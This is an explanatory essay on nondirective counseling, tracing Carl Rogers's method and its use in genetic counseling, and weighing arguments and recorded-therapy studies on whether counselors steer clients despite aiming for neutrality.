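# Nondirective counseling and the evidence that counselors still steer their clients

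## What nondirective helping is and where the ideal came from

Nondirective counseling is a form of help in which the helper supports clients in reaching their own decisions and does not guide them to an outcome the helper has chosen. The American psychologist Carl Rogers set out the method in his 1942 book *Counseling and Psychotherapy*, and it grew into the school of psychotherapy now called person-centered. Genetic counseling, which helps people who face decisions about inherited conditions, genetic tests or an affected pregnancy, later adopted the same principle. German and Swiss law requires nondirective counseling for prenatal tests, for tests that look for a disease before symptoms appear, and for tests related to family planning, according to *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* (Eichinger, Elger and colleagues, 2024). Critics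 doubt that any helper can be fully nondirective.

Suppose a pregnant woman's blood test shows a raised chance, say 1 in 50, that the fetus has Down syndrome. Her counselor has explained that amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, would show almost for certain whether it does, but carries a small risk of miscarriage. The woman asks, "What would you do?" A directive counselor might reply, "I'd have the test. It's better to know." A nondirective one might say, "You've heard all the facts and you still don't know what to do, and it would be a relief if somebody else could decide." This reply reflects what the woman seems to feel and leaves the decision with her. She may go on to say that she dreads the needle less than the choice she might face afterward, which she had not put into words before.

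Eichinger and colleagues interviewed twenty medical geneticists, one of whom claimed to be nondirective but did not take the word to mean "locking arms and not telling." When clients asked directly, this geneticist would tell them what he or she would probably decide, then add that this need not be the best decision for them and that someone who has never been in their situation can't be sure anyway.

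### Rogers's method

Rogers started from dissatisfaction with the methods of his time. According to Lietaer, in *La evolucion historica del paradigma de Carl Rogers*, his 1942 book rejected not only ordering and forbidding but also gentler means such as advice, interpretation, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance. Lietaer traces this change of mind to a case from Rogers's years at a child guidance clinic in Rochester, New York. A mother had brought in her badly behaved son, and the staff decided that the trouble stemmed from her rejection of him. Rogers gently tried to get her to see this for about twelve interviews, then suggested that they stop because they were getting nowhere. She agreed, but on her way out she asked whether he ever took adults for treatment. She then described a deeply troubled marriage, which was very different from the history he had drawn up, and he mostly listened.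 After many more interviews, the marriage had improved and the son's behavior problem had disappeared. The story helps explain where the idea came from, but it is weak evidence that the idea is right, because it is a single case retold decades later by the man whose theory it supports.

The staff had defined the problem as the mother's rejection of her son, while she would have started with her husband. Rogers concluded that defining the problem should be up to the client, as it is in the nondirective method. Morrow (1954) described the procedure to psychologists in Puerto Rico in *The Non-Directive Method in Counseling and Teaching*. The client chooses which subjects to discuss or avoid, sets the pace, and decides how many visits there will be and when to stop. The therapist takes no history and asks no probing questions. According to Rogers, clients who come to see themselves more clearly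 then choose new goals on their own initiative, and the therapist does not propose any.

The therapist's main remaining task is reflection, which means restating what the client has said or seems to feel, without adding advice. If a student says that his father will never forgive him for leaving medical school, "You're afraid of losing him over this" is a reflection. "You still need his approval" is an interpretation, because it offers the therapist's theory of the student. The difference is slight, and Brodley, in the essay *Client-Centered Therapy*, bases it on the therapist's intention. She argues that even a guess about what the client is trying to express counts as empathic understanding, so long as its only purpose is to ask "is this what you mean?" and let the client decide whether it is right.

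The fullest early statement is a talk that Rogers gave to hospital staff in Topeka, Kansas, which he published as *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* (1946). He listed six conditions for the method to work:

- The counselor treats clients as responsible for themselves and is willing to leave that responsibility with them.
- The counselor relies on the client's own drive toward maturity and independence to bring about change.
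- The atmosphere is warm and permissive enough for the client to voice any feeling, however absurd or contradictory, or to keep it back.
- Limits apply to behavior and never to attitudes. A child may not break the window but is free to feel like breaking it.
- The counselor uses only techniques that convey understanding and acceptance, and acceptance here means "neither approval nor disapproval."
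- The counselor refrains from anything contrary to the rest, which rules out questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance.

Lietaer quotes two later therapists, Tomlinson and Whitney, on what is wrong with reassurance, even though it seems kind. Telling people in pain that they shouldn't feel that way implies that the feeling is bad or unimportant, and therapists often say it to calm their own discomfort.

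The six conditions rest on Rogers's claim that nearly everyone has forces toward growth that are strong enough to drive therapy by themselves, which he insisted on calling a discovery. He argued that clients know which subjects they are ready to explore and stop before a painful one brings on panic. He also believed that they reach more accurate insights than anyone could give them and can tell when they have finished. Other schools also spoke of the client's strength, but he thought they trusted it the way a mother trusts an adolescent to run his own life, provided he goes in directions she approves of.

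Rogers's evidence was that the process was predictable. William Snyder, a psychologist who had analyzed a number of cases, found that they ran roughly parallel. Clients first released feelings, then gained insight, then made more positive choices and acted on them. Rogers took this regularity as a sign of common forces within clients. But the cases would also run parallel if counselors were all encouraging the same things without noticing it. Rogers conceded that his earlier published cases, including the case of Herbert Bryan in the 1942 book, contained "vestiges of subtle directiveness," which he said he and his colleagues had gradually dropped.

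He also cared how therapy turned out. He expected clients to become more mature, less tense and more in harmony with the social needs of others, but he gave up any say in which particular choices would take them there.

### From a technique to an attitude

The method has had three names. Rogers first called it nondirective therapy. He gradually changed this to client-centered therapy because, according to Simply Psychology's *Person-Centred Therapy*, critics objected that "nondirective" described only what the therapist withheld. The 1946 talk uses both terms, and the newer one became the title of his 1951 book, *Client-Centered Therapy*. "Person-centered" came into use from the mid-1970s, partly because the ideas had spread well beyond the clinic. In *Philosophy & Aims*, the Association for the Development of the Person-Centered Approach asks teachers, parents and managers for the same nondirective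 attitude that it asks of therapists. Brodley uses "person-centered therapy" for a family of practices and "client-centered therapy" for the one in that family that puts the most weight on not directing.

The emphasis changed along with the names. Morrow observed that the 1942 book was mostly about technique, whereas the 1951 book made technique secondary to the therapist's attitude. A young minister in training, whom Rogers quoted in 1946, went through the same change. At first he worried about wording, such as when he reflected the content of a remark but missed the feeling. Later he wondered whether it was right to leave people helpless when he could show them the way out, and he concluded that the answer depended on whether he really believed they could find it themselves.

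Rogers eventually described the attitude in terms of genuineness, empathic understanding and unconditional positive regard. Unconditional positive regard, a concept Stanley Standal introduced in 1954, is acceptance that does not depend on what the client says or does. Rogers, as quoted by Brodley, describes it as an accepting attitude "toward whatever the client is at that moment." This is a demanding standard, because a therapist can make the regard conditional without giving any advice, for example by responding more warmly when a client plans to leave a bad marriage than when the client wavers.

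Once the attitude mattered more than the technique, therapists had to reconsider how to respond when a client asked for their opinion. Lietaer cites a list of early rules from Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and therapist who worked with Rogers: don't answer the client's questions, don't express your own opinion, and if the client is silent, stay silent too. According to Lietaer, client-centered therapists relaxed these rules between about 1955 and 1962. Gendlin came to answer nearly always. He gave his view briefly, showed the steps of thought behind it, and then told the client that it probably didn't fit, because the client was a different person. Brodley starts from a stricter position but arrives at a similar practice. She thinks a therapist who decides which questions it is good for clients to have answered is exercising authority over them, so refusing to answer can itself be directive.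 In her view, therapists may still decline, but they should give a personal reason, such as not knowing enough, and shouldn't claim that refusing is for the client's good.

### How genetic counseling took up the rule

The rule has a different history in genetic counseling. In the first half of the twentieth century, eugenics, the program of improving a population's heredity by influencing or controlling who has children, had wide support in Europe and the United States. Governments acted on it, in some places through forced sterilization. The geneticist Sheldon Reed coined the term "genetic counseling" in 1947, two years after the defeat of Nazi Germany. *Genetic counseling*, an account of how the practice developed in Germany, quotes him later explaining that he thought of it as "a kind of social work without eugenic connotations." Reed believed that counseling served the individual family,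 unlike eugenics, which served the interests of the larger society.

That distinction settles whom the counselor works for but mostly leaves open whether the counselor may favor an outcome. *Interpreting the Genetic Revolution* (Stillwell, 2013), a history of the American field that draws on 25 oral history interviews with counselors, quotes Reed's 1955 textbook, which ranks "the desire for a happy family of normal children" among the strongest human motivations. A counselor who assumes this about every couple already has a fair idea of what they ought to want before meeting them.

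Eichinger and colleagues date nondirectiveness as a stated principle of genetic counseling to the end of the 1960s in the United States and the 1980s internationally. They connect it with the wish to break with eugenics, a reaction against paternalistic medicine, and the growing recognition of women's rights, above all in reproduction. Rogers started from a different kind of reason. Lietaer stresses that the therapists' rule grew out of a therapeutic need, because directing clients hadn't worked, and did not express a "preference for democracy". Evidence that clients did better with advice would therefore weaken the case for withholding it. The geneticists' reasons concern who has the right to decide about a pregnancy, so a finding that couples who took advice were happier would not answer them. Some therapists, however, have also come to treat the rule as a matter of principle. Brodley,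 for example, holds that client-centered premises exclude directiveness whatever advantages it might bring in a given case.

In 1975 a committee of the American Society of Human Genetics published a definition of genetic counseling that the field quoted for decades. It describes a process of communication in which trained people help an individual or family understand the medical facts, how heredity contributes to the disorder, how likely it is to recur, and the options for dealing with that risk. They also help the family "choose the course of action which seems appropriate to them" and make the best possible adjustment to the disorder or the risk. The phrase "to them" makes the family the judge of the decision, though the definition does not use the word "nondirective." In *The Evaluation of Genetic Counseling*, Rosenstock and Shaw (1977) reported a committee's advice on how to study such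 services. They listed nondirective counseling alongside directive and participatory counseling as approaches that an investigator should record. They also warned that neither the family nor the counselor could easily say what was "appropriate," and suggested asking instead whether a decision was consistent with the family's knowledge and values.

Male physician-geneticists led the American field in the 1940s and 1950s, but by the 1980s and 1990s women with master's degrees made up most of it. Stillwell argues that nondirectiveness and client-centeredness distanced these counselors from the field's eugenic origins and from the traditional doctor-patient relationship. The rule therefore had a professional use as well as an ethical one. But it doesn't depend on having a separate profession, since physicians still do most of the counseling in Germany and Switzerland and have a legal duty to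 be nondirective.

Genetic counselors could not adopt Rogers's rules unchanged. His therapist could leave the facts of a client's life to the client, but a couple who both carry the gene for cystic fibrosis cannot work out by introspection that each pregnancy has a one in four chance of being affected. The counselor has to tell them, and so has to choose what to say and in what order. The therapy cases Rogers described in 1946 ran from three to thirty interviews, and the client decided when to stop, whereas a pregnant woman may have one appointment and a decision due within days. A therapist also waits for the client to raise a subject, while a genetics service offers tests. One geneticist told Eichinger and colleagues that the clinic's letters describe a test as "offered" and avoid using "indicated" on its own, because it would sound like an order. Even so, an offer from a hospital suggests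 that someone there thinks the test is worth having.

### Three senses of neutrality

People who ask whether a counselor was neutral may mean quite different things, and the woman who is deciding about amniocentesis can illustrate them.

A helper is *neutral in aim* when they do not intend any particular outcome. The woman's counselor meets this standard if she has no wish, open or hidden, for the woman to have the test or refuse it. *What it really means to be non directive*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, cites the therapists Moon and Rice for a version of this view. They say that two people in a relationship will always influence each other, and that the nondirective attitude is an intention not to use that influence for any agenda the therapist has for the client. Eichinger and colleagues use a definition from the geneticist Angus Clarke that also concerns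 aim, in which a nondirective approach "aims not to guide" the patient to a predetermined outcome.

A helper is *neutral in conduct* when the helper's words and responses do not favor any option. The same counselor would tell the woman that 1 in 50 such pregnancies is affected and also that 49 in 50 are not, and would sound equally interested whether she leaned toward the test or away from it. A counselor with a strong private opinion could manage this with enough discipline, while one with no opinion could fail out of habit or through careless wording. Rogers asked for neutrality in both aim and conduct. His list of forbidden acts covers conduct, and he also addressed aim by telling therapists to give up the temptation to guide clients subtly.

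A helper is *neutral in effect* when the client ends up no closer to any option than they would have been under an agreed comparison, such as no conversation. If 60 of every 100 women in this position have the test after reading a leaflet, and 60 of every 100 similar women have it after reading the leaflet and seeing the counselor, her sessions are neutral in effect for the group, though individual women may have changed their minds in both directions. If the second figure is 80, she is steering, meaning that her influence moves clients in a consistent direction, whether or not she intends it.

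Steering in this sense is not always a fault. Suppose most women come in believing that the chance of Down syndrome is 1 in 2 and learn that it is 1 in 50. Many will then decline a test they had meant to have, because the counselor told them the truth. The result also depends on what counseling is compared with, since a leaflet can influence people too. Rosenstock and Shaw suggested following up people who had not responded to an invitation to counseling, to see how much they changed without it. This comparison group is convenient but could mislead, because people who ignore the invitation may already have made up their minds.

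## Arguments about whether a helper can be neutral

Arguments against nondirectiveness use different senses of neutrality. Some claim that therapists want a particular outcome, and others that therapists influence the outcome even without meaning to. A therapist who says "I had no agenda" answers the first claim but not the second. If nearly all of the therapist's clients left their husbands, that pattern would still suggest influence.

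### Control that nobody intends

B. F. Skinner made the most general of the arguments. He was a behaviorist, a psychologist who explained what people do by their surroundings, and above all by reinforcement, meaning consequences that make a kind of behavior more frequent. He and Rogers debated in Chicago in September 1956, at the annual meeting of the American Psychological Association, and *Science* published the exchange that November as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (Rogers and Skinner, 1956). Applied to therapy, Skinner's argument is roughly this:

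- Anything in a person's surroundings that makes some behavior more or less likely controls that behavior, whether or not anyone intends it.
- A therapist's attention, warmth and silence are part of the client's surroundings, and they make some behavior more or less likely.
- Therefore the therapist controls the client's behavior, even while sincerely denying it.

According to Dooley's *Kuhn and Psychology*, Skinner complained that people condemn coercion and compulsion but allow inducement and persuasion, although all four are forms of control that differ only in how effective and how visible they are. He thought the milder forms seem acceptable because they leave people with an illusion of choice.

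This is an argument against neutrality in effect. It doesn't depend on the helper's intentions, so it would apply equally to a leaflet or a computer program, and a therapist could accept all of it and still be neutral in aim. Much of its force also depends on a very broad use of the word "control." If every influence counts as control, then a therapist who listens and a therapist who threatens are both controlling the client, and anyone who wants to know whether Rogers's method differs from ordinary advice has to ask without using that word.

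Rogers accepted that, from a scientific viewpoint, behavior is best understood as the result of what came before. But he argued that behavioral scientists could compare methods of control without being able to show scientifically that controlling people was a good idea, because somebody has to choose that purpose first. Engineers, similarly, can work out how to build a bridge but can't use engineering to decide whether it is worth having. Rogers also said he had seen clients become submissive, conforming and rigid when their therapists controlled them, and open, flexible and creative when their therapists refused to do so. He thought the experience of responsible choice was as plain a fact as causation, and that denying it was as narrow as denying that a science of behavior is possible.

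The appeal to therapy also supports Skinner's position. If refusing to control clients reliably makes them more open and flexible, then the therapist's manner changes them in a predictable direction. Rogers accepted this. In *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, he described psychology as a science of "if-then" relationships and counted therapy among them, with certain attitudes in the therapist predictably followed by certain changes in the client. He gave up only a say in the client's particular choices, so his defense depends on therapists being able to change what clients are like without favoring any of their possible decisions. He asserted that this was possible, but he did not measure whether it was.

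Skinner doubted that the client was choosing at all. He argued that when a therapist gives up control, it passes "to forces in other parts of the client's world" and not to an inner self. This may be a good argument against free will, but it is an odd one to use against the therapist's neutrality. If a therapist steps back and a woman's husband, church and finances determine her decision, she may not be free in the sense that Rogers cared about, but the therapist isn't steering her. Skinner called therapy only a small part of the client's world, which suggests that the therapist's share of the control might be small too.

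Neither man conceded afterward. In a 1962 dialogue, transcribed in Integral Life's *Debate Analysis*, Rogers described clients who moved from feeling controlled toward feeling free to choose. That feeling doesn't show that they were free, because people can feel free under an influence they haven't noticed. Skinner later wrote, in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 11*, that help and control "are not alternatives," since arranging someone's environment is a way of helping and, if he was right, the only way. In the foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 7*, he named Rogers as a therapist who insisted that he exercised no control at all. This is a little unfair, because Rogers reserved the word "control" for imposing something from outside and did not claim to have no influence.

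### What an offer implies

Skinner's argument covers every helper and predicts nothing about where clients will end up. The geneticist Angus Clarke made a much more specific one. Clarke (1991), in *Is non-directive genetic counselling possible?*, argued that prenatal testing directs women before the counselor has expressed any opinion. His reasoning has two steps:

- Offering a pregnant woman a prenatal test tacitly recommends that she accept it.
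- Recommending the test tacitly recommends ending the pregnancy if the fetus turns out to be affected.
- Therefore a counselor who offers the test has tacitly recommended ending an affected pregnancy.

He concluded that nondirectiveness in this setting is "inevitably a sham," a phrase quoted in Wolff and Jung's *Nondirectiveness and Genetic Counseling* (1995). He added that it lets counselors disclaim moral responsibility and leave all of it to the parents.

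The argument is about conduct, because it treats the offer as an act that favors an option. How far an offer amounts to a recommendation depends on how it comes about. A host who offers tea isn't advising anyone to drink it. A hospital's offer is more like a recommendation, especially if every woman over a certain age gets the same letter. A counselor can weaken the suggestion by saying that many women decline and that the clinic's staff are equally happy to look after them. If the woman asked about the test herself, there may be no suggestion at all. So the argument's first step holds fairly well for routine offers but poorly when the woman raises the test herself.

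Whether recommending a prenatal test implies support for abortion depends on what else the result is useful for. If a fetus may have hemophilia, doctors who know can plan a gentler delivery, so recommending that test implies little about whether to end the pregnancy. Amniocentesis for Down syndrome is a harder case. Parents who would continue the pregnancy anyway could avoid the risk of miscarriage by finding out at the birth, though some still want the months to prepare. Wolff and Jung discuss guidelines that oblige doctors to recommend amniocentesis to women of 35, and they reasonably ask what the purpose could be apart from selective abortion. Even so, advising someone to find out is different from advising them what to do about the result.

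Other geneticists replied to Clarke's article in *The Lancet*, and Clarke contributed a further letter, *Non-directive genetic counselling* (1991), later that year. A difficulty for his position is that withholding the offer of a test isn't neutral either. A counselor who knows about a test and keeps quiet makes it more likely, without the woman's knowledge, that the pregnancy will continue. If offering and not offering both favor an outcome, a service that has the test available cannot be neutral, and the individual counselor is not to blame for that.

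Whether a counselor is neutral also depends on what the counselor is compared with. Suppose a clinic's letter has offered the test to every woman, and those who then see a counselor accept it at the same rate as those who do not. By that comparison, the counselor's effect is neutral, even though the clinic as a whole leads many more women to have the test than would have thought of it themselves.

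Clarke has better support on aims. West (1993), in *Born Imperfect*, reports Clarke's view that geneticists should be concerned with the welfare of people who have genetic disorders, not with preventing the disorders by termination. But in a survey of medical geneticists in 19 countries by Dorothy Wertz and John Fletcher, cited by Wolff and Jung, 100 percent named helping individuals decide as a goal of genetic counseling, and 97 percent also named preventing genetic disease. Before birth, if there is no treatment, prevention means not having the child. Clarke gave the example of a test done for another reason that reveals an unusual number of sex chromosomes, which often has mild effects. If the woman has an abortion, he observed, doctors usually regard the test as a success, not as a harm caused by medicine. A counselor could be personally indifferent to the outcome and still work for a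 service that judges success this way.

### Advice without pressure

The psychologist Seymour Kessler thought that his colleagues in genetic counseling had misunderstood directiveness. In *Psychological aspects of genetic counseling. VII. Thoughts on directiveness* (1992), he described directive and nondirective counseling as two strategies of persuasion. Directive counselors try to influence what clients do, and nondirective counselors try to influence how clients think. He saw a need for both, though he suspected that counselors sometimes became directive because they were poor interviewers. His view agrees with Skinner's that counselors who avoid giving advice still influence people, and in effect it abandons the idea that counseling can be neutral.

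In 1997 Kessler redefined directiveness as a form of persuasive pressure, which made it distinct from giving advice. Under this definition, advice can be nondirective if the counselor gives an opinion without pressing the client to accept it. But if the point of avoiding pressure is to protect clients' ability to decide for themselves, a counselor who avoids it by saying nothing may still leave them unable to decide.

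Wolff and Jung take an example from a session held by the geneticist F. C. Fraser. A couple had had a child with trisomy 13, a severe disorder caused by an extra chromosome. The risk of its happening again was low, and amniocentesis could detect it. The mother wanted the test. The father said he didn't believe in abortion, and then asked what they should do. Fraser told them that it wasn't his problem, and that they would have to settle it with their consciences and each other. After talking a little more, they asked what he would do. He replied that nobody can say for certain, but that he thought he would use the test to make sure it didn't happen again.

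By the usual rule, Fraser's refusal to answer was correct and giving an opinion was a lapse. Wolff and Jung think both replies were bad, because the refusal probably made a stuck couple feel more helpless, and the opinion took the mother's side without revealing the values behind it or addressing the father's objection. They think Fraser should have pointed out that the couple disagreed, acknowledged how they felt about it, and helped them talk about that. They also cite Kessler's suspicion that counselors who answer such questions and counselors who dodge them are often both trying to keep control of the situation.

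The case supports Kessler's claim that silence can fail a client. It's less clear that advice can be separated so easily from pressure in a clinic. Wilkins describes a common criticism of person-centered therapy, that the therapist has knowledge and expertise the client lacks and so controls the session whatever anyone intends. Rogers's own theory may make this problem worse, because it requires the client to be already vulnerable or anxious. A mild "I would probably have it" may strongly influence a frightened person who has one appointment. BACP cites a related warning from the therapist Gillian Proctor that the intentions clients see in a therapist may differ greatly from the therapist's actual intentions.

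Counseling can also be nondirective under Kessler's redefinition without being neutral in its effect. A counselor might, whenever a woman asks, calmly say that she would have the test herself, explain why, and make it easy to disagree. If 75 of every 100 women then have the test, when 60 would have done so otherwise, she has steered them without being directive in Kessler's later sense. He might reply that this is harmless as long as the additional 15 thought it over and made up their own minds. That may well be right, but it is a claim about autonomy and would not satisfy someone who wanted counselors to have no effect on the abortion rate.

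### A means to growth or a form of respect

Therapists had a similar dispute about the purpose of nondirectiveness. The psychologist David Cain argued that some clients do not grow under a nondirective therapist, and that a therapist who insists on nondirectiveness with them is no longer person-centered. Barry Grant replied in 1990 by drawing a distinction. *非指示性に関するCainとGrantの論争* (中田, 今林 and colleagues, 2015), a Japanese account of the exchange, follows it through to Cain's rejoinder.

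Grant said that Cain was defending *instrumental* nondirectiveness. On this view, therapists avoid directing clients because this helps clients grow, so they should give direction when avoiding it doesn't help. Grant preferred *principled* nondirectiveness, which starts from the client's right to self-determination. On this view, a therapist who decides what is good for a client fails to respect that right, so therapists should not do this even when it would work or when a client is difficult.

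Evidence of influence weakens the instrumental view much more than it weakens Grant's. Suppose recordings show a therapist growing warmer whenever clients voice an insight about themselves, and insights become more frequent as therapy goes on. Charles Truax reported something like this about Rogers in 1966. The instrumental view favored nondirectiveness because clients improved when nobody directed them. If the therapist was directing them all along without realizing it, their improvement may be due to the direction, and more direction might have helped them more. The same recordings do not refute Grant, whose principle forbids the therapist to decide for the client, because a therapist who warms to an insight without noticing has not made a decision.

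Once a therapist has seen from recordings how his warmth influences clients, carrying on as before becomes a choice. Respect for the client's self-determination seems to require him to even out his responses or tell clients about the pattern. Defining nondirectiveness by the therapist's attitude also makes it impossible to disprove with recordings, because nothing on a tape can show that a therapist lacks the attitude. The principle is then compatible with any finding about influence, so it can't reassure a client who is worried about being influenced.

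Cain replied that Grant's idea of respect was itself only a hypothesis, which the therapist brings from outside without knowing whether it is good for the client. Grant could answer that respect was never a prediction about benefit, so it doesn't need to be justified by evidence of benefit. But Cain has a point about what respect consists of, because a client who has asked for guidance three times and received a reflection each time may not feel respected. BACP acknowledges that some clients will not want nondirective counseling, and a right to self-determination presumably includes the right to ask for something else.

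Edwin Kahn reopened the question in 1999 with a critique of nondirectivity, arguing that therapists' theories and personalities inevitably shape what they hear in a client's words and which part they answer. Tony Merry and Barbara Brodley replied in 2002 that nondirectiveness is an attitude and does not require therapists to have no influence. Person-centered writers now mostly accept Kahn's premise. BACP cites Brian Levitt's view that who we are affects how we see another person, and therefore how that person responds to us. It also quotes Brodley's later statement that nondirective therapists expect to influence clients by "freeing the client" to find his or her own ways of changing.

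Merry and Brodley seem to be right about the definition. Kahn criticized therapists for failing to be neutral in conduct and effect, but those therapists had promised only to be neutral in aim. Still, his observation makes even that promise harder to check. If a therapist's theory shapes what she hears, it probably also shapes what she notices about herself. A therapist who believes that healthy people leave unhappy marriages may steer a client toward leaving and think she is only following the client's lead. Her report that she has no agenda is therefore rather weak evidence, and someone else has to look at the sessions.

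### Influence that both sides want

Wolff and Jung, who worked in human genetics at the University of Freiburg, wanted to drop the words "directive" and "nondirective" from genetic counseling. They start from the premise that "we cannot not influence people." They add that clients hope counseling will make a difference to them, and that counselors intend it to. They conclude that influence is not a fault in itself, because it is unavoidable and both sides want it, and that the profession should ask how counselors influence clients and for what purpose.

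They also argued that geneticists were so attached to the word "nondirective", which they rarely defined, because it protected them from the accusation of eugenics. It also spared them from admitting that their goals might conflict with the client's, as when a counselor hopes to prevent a second affected child and the family would prefer not to know the risk. This may be true, but it is a reason to criticize how geneticists used the word more than the rule itself, since people can hold a sound principle for self-serving reasons.

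Without a limit, this conclusion could be used to excuse any pressure. Wolff and Jung take their limit from Lietaer, who distinguishes two kinds of reinforcement. *Formal* reinforcement encourages clients to explore and express their own experience, while *content* reinforcement pushes them toward attitudes or actions the counselor has picked. Asking a woman to forget the figures for a moment and imagine life with each decision would be formal reinforcement. Looking relieved when she imagines life without a disabled child would be content reinforcement, which Wolff and Jung reject as a violation of her autonomy and probably ineffective.

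They apply the same idea to information. If a client mentions a relative with Huntington disease, an untreatable inherited disorder of the brain, the counselor should first say that there is something the client could learn, discuss what knowing it would mean, and then let the client choose whether to hear it. But if the condition is an inherited bowel disorder that doctors can treat, they think the counselor has a duty to speak. They allow counselors to sometimes answer "What would you do in my place?", as long as counselors present the answer as one person's view and soon return the conversation to the client's life. They expect this to be rare in a single short appointment, since the question is usually a sign of helplessness.

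Clients probably have not agreed to as much influence as this argument requires. A woman who wants help with thinking has not necessarily asked to be steered toward a test. Wolff and Jung themselves cite a finding by Wertz and colleagues that in only 26 percent of genetic counseling sessions, the counselor and client each knew the main topics the other wanted to discuss. Without that knowledge, they can hardly have agreed on how one should influence the other. Wolff and Jung sensibly answer that counselors should settle the purpose openly at the start, but in doing so they concede that the shared wish is often missing.

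The distinction between form and content may not hold either. Suppose a counselor encourages every woman to say more about her feelings and has no preference about the test. More of the women may decline if the feelings that come up are mostly dread of the needle and of miscarriage, and more may accept if they are mostly fear of having a disabled child. The counselor has reinforced only talking about feelings, but could still have steered the whole group. Clarke, Glyn Elwyn and Jonathon Gray later discussed shared decision-making, in which clinician and client work toward a decision together, in *Shared decision making and non-directiveness in genetic counselling* (2000). But a joint decision can lean toward the clinician's side in the same way.

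The importance of these arguments depends on how many decisions counseling changes, which they do not establish. Skinner's premises would be true whether counseling changed the minds of one woman in a thousand or half of them, and even if changes in opposite directions canceled out. Clarke's argument implies that counseling moves women toward testing and abortion, but not how many. Wolff and Jung mention retrospective studies in which counselors who openly discouraged high-risk couples from having children were no more effective at it than counselors who called themselves nondirective. That could mean that neither group had much influence, or that the nondirective counselors discouraged couples just as effectively without saying so. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know what the counselors said and what similar couples decided without counseling. Wolff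 and Jung noted in 1995 that nobody had yet done a prospective study of genetic counseling that could show the effects of each strategy.

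## Recordings of psychotherapy: did Rogers respond selectively?

Before anyone recorded therapy, people had to rely on the therapist's notes to learn what happened in a session. A therapist writing from memory leaves out most of the small responses, such as an "mm-hmm" or a slightly fuller reflection. A therapist who steers without noticing probably does so through these responses.

Bozarth (2026) credits Rogers and his colleagues with being the first to study audio recordings of therapy to find out what happened in it. Rogers's 1942 book included a word-for-word transcript of all eight interviews with a client he called Herbert Bryan. According to Brodley, he presented his theory of therapy as a set of hypotheses for others to try out and use in research. Critics later used his cases against him, which was possible only because he had let others see them.

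Recordings allow outsiders to look for selective reinforcement, in which a helper responds more warmly to some kinds of statement than to others, and the favored kinds become more frequent because of this. A recording is good evidence of how the therapist responded, but much weaker evidence of why the client changed.

### Approval and disapproval in the Herbert Bryan case

The psychologist Edward Murray published an analysis of the Bryan transcript in 1956. Varble (1964) outlines the scoring in *An Exploratory Analysis of Hostility in Psychotherapy*. Murray coded the client's statements as expressing a need, anxiety about a need, or the frustration of a need. The needs included sex and dependency, meaning the desire to be taken care of by others. He then coded the therapist's responses as mildly approving or mildly disapproving.

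A therapist can convey approval or disapproval without sounding judgmental. In an invented example, a client says, "I wish somebody would just tell me what to do." The reply "It would be a relief to hand it over" acknowledges the wish. The reply "And yet you came here on your own" shifts attention to the client's independence, and a coder might reasonably score it as mild disapproval of dependency.

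Murray found that the client made approved kinds of statement more often over the course of therapy, and disapproved kinds less often. Caracena (1963), in *Verbal Reinforcement of Client Dependency in the Initial Stage of Psychotherapy*, reports that Murray found a correlation of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match) between the number of approvals in an hour and the share of the client's talk that fell into the approved categories. The correlation for disapproval was also 0.97. Murray added that the approvals became stronger and more frequent as therapy went on.

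These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they could arise even if the therapist's approval had no effect. If a therapist approves of one in five statements about independence throughout the therapy, an hour with 10 such statements will contain about 2 approvals, and an hour with 50 will contain about 10. The two counts will be almost perfectly correlated, because more statements give the therapist more chances to approve. The Bryan case also provided only eight hours to compare.

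Murray's results are better evidence about the therapist's behavior. If Rogers had accepted everything equally, Murray should not have found that he consistently approved of some subjects and disapproved of others. But Murray was describing in detail a fault that Rogers had already admitted in 1946, and the analysis did not establish whether Rogers's later practice was different.

### Drawing out a topic

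Caracena had a different objection to Murray. When a therapist says "Tell me more about that," the client may say more without learning anything or becoming more likely to raise the subject next week. Rogers's approvals and the talk he approved of became more frequent together, so Caracena argued that the increase showed only that approval draws out more of the same talk. To show learning, a researcher would have to find that the same encouragement worked better over time, or that clients increasingly raised the subject without encouragement.

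Caracena was one of several doctoral students at Michigan State University who looked for such effects in recordings from the university's counseling center. They used a coding system that the psychologist Albert Bandura and two colleagues had adapted from Murray's in 1960. C. L. Winder, who supervised some of the students, had developed it further. Judges listened to sequences in which the client spoke, the therapist responded and the client spoke again. They coded the therapist's response as *approach* if it was designed to get the client to say more about the topic, and as *avoidance* if it was designed to discourage or divert the client.

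In all three studies, clients tended to continue with a topic immediately after the therapist approached it and to drop it after the therapist avoided it. Caracena studied talk about dependency in 72 early interviews with 60 clients. Kopplin (1965), in *Eliciting Responses in Client-Therapist Interaction*, studied six kinds of talk, including hostility, friendship and sex, in 46 first interviews by 31 therapists. Varble studied hostility in 80 interviews with 16 clients, from the beginning of therapy to the end.

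The coding partly guarantees this result, because judges deciding whether a remark was designed to draw the client out will mostly choose the sort of remark that does. Still, clients in these studies followed the cues readily, even in their first hour. Caracena thought the cues drew on a habit clients brought from other relationships, such as those with parents and teachers.

There was much less evidence of learning. In Caracena's recordings, clients whose therapists usually encouraged talk about dependency raised it slightly more often as the hour went on, but the increase was not statistically significant. Varble found that approach worked equally well in the first and last interviews, and that the clients' hostility did not change in any common direction over the whole of therapy.

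The absence of learning matters less for nondirectiveness than it did for Caracena's theory. If a woman spends an hour on her anger at her husband because the therapist keeps responding to it, the therapist has steered that hour, whether or not she has learned anything. But the absence of learning does make the steering less likely to last. If she returns to her own concerns as soon as the therapist stops encouraging the subject, the hour may have little influence on whether she leaves her husband a year later.

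Evidence that encouragement affected anything beyond the conversation was mixed. In 1962, Winder and his colleagues found that clients tended to stay in therapy if their therapists encouraged talk about dependency, and to leave early if their therapists avoided it. But three of the therapists had only clients who left, so the therapists' personalities might have been responsible. Caracena tried to get recordings from each therapist of both clients who stayed and clients who left, and found no such link. The clients who stayed were the ones their therapists found more likable. Kopplin found that encouragement to express feelings was unrelated to whether therapists later rated the treatment a success.

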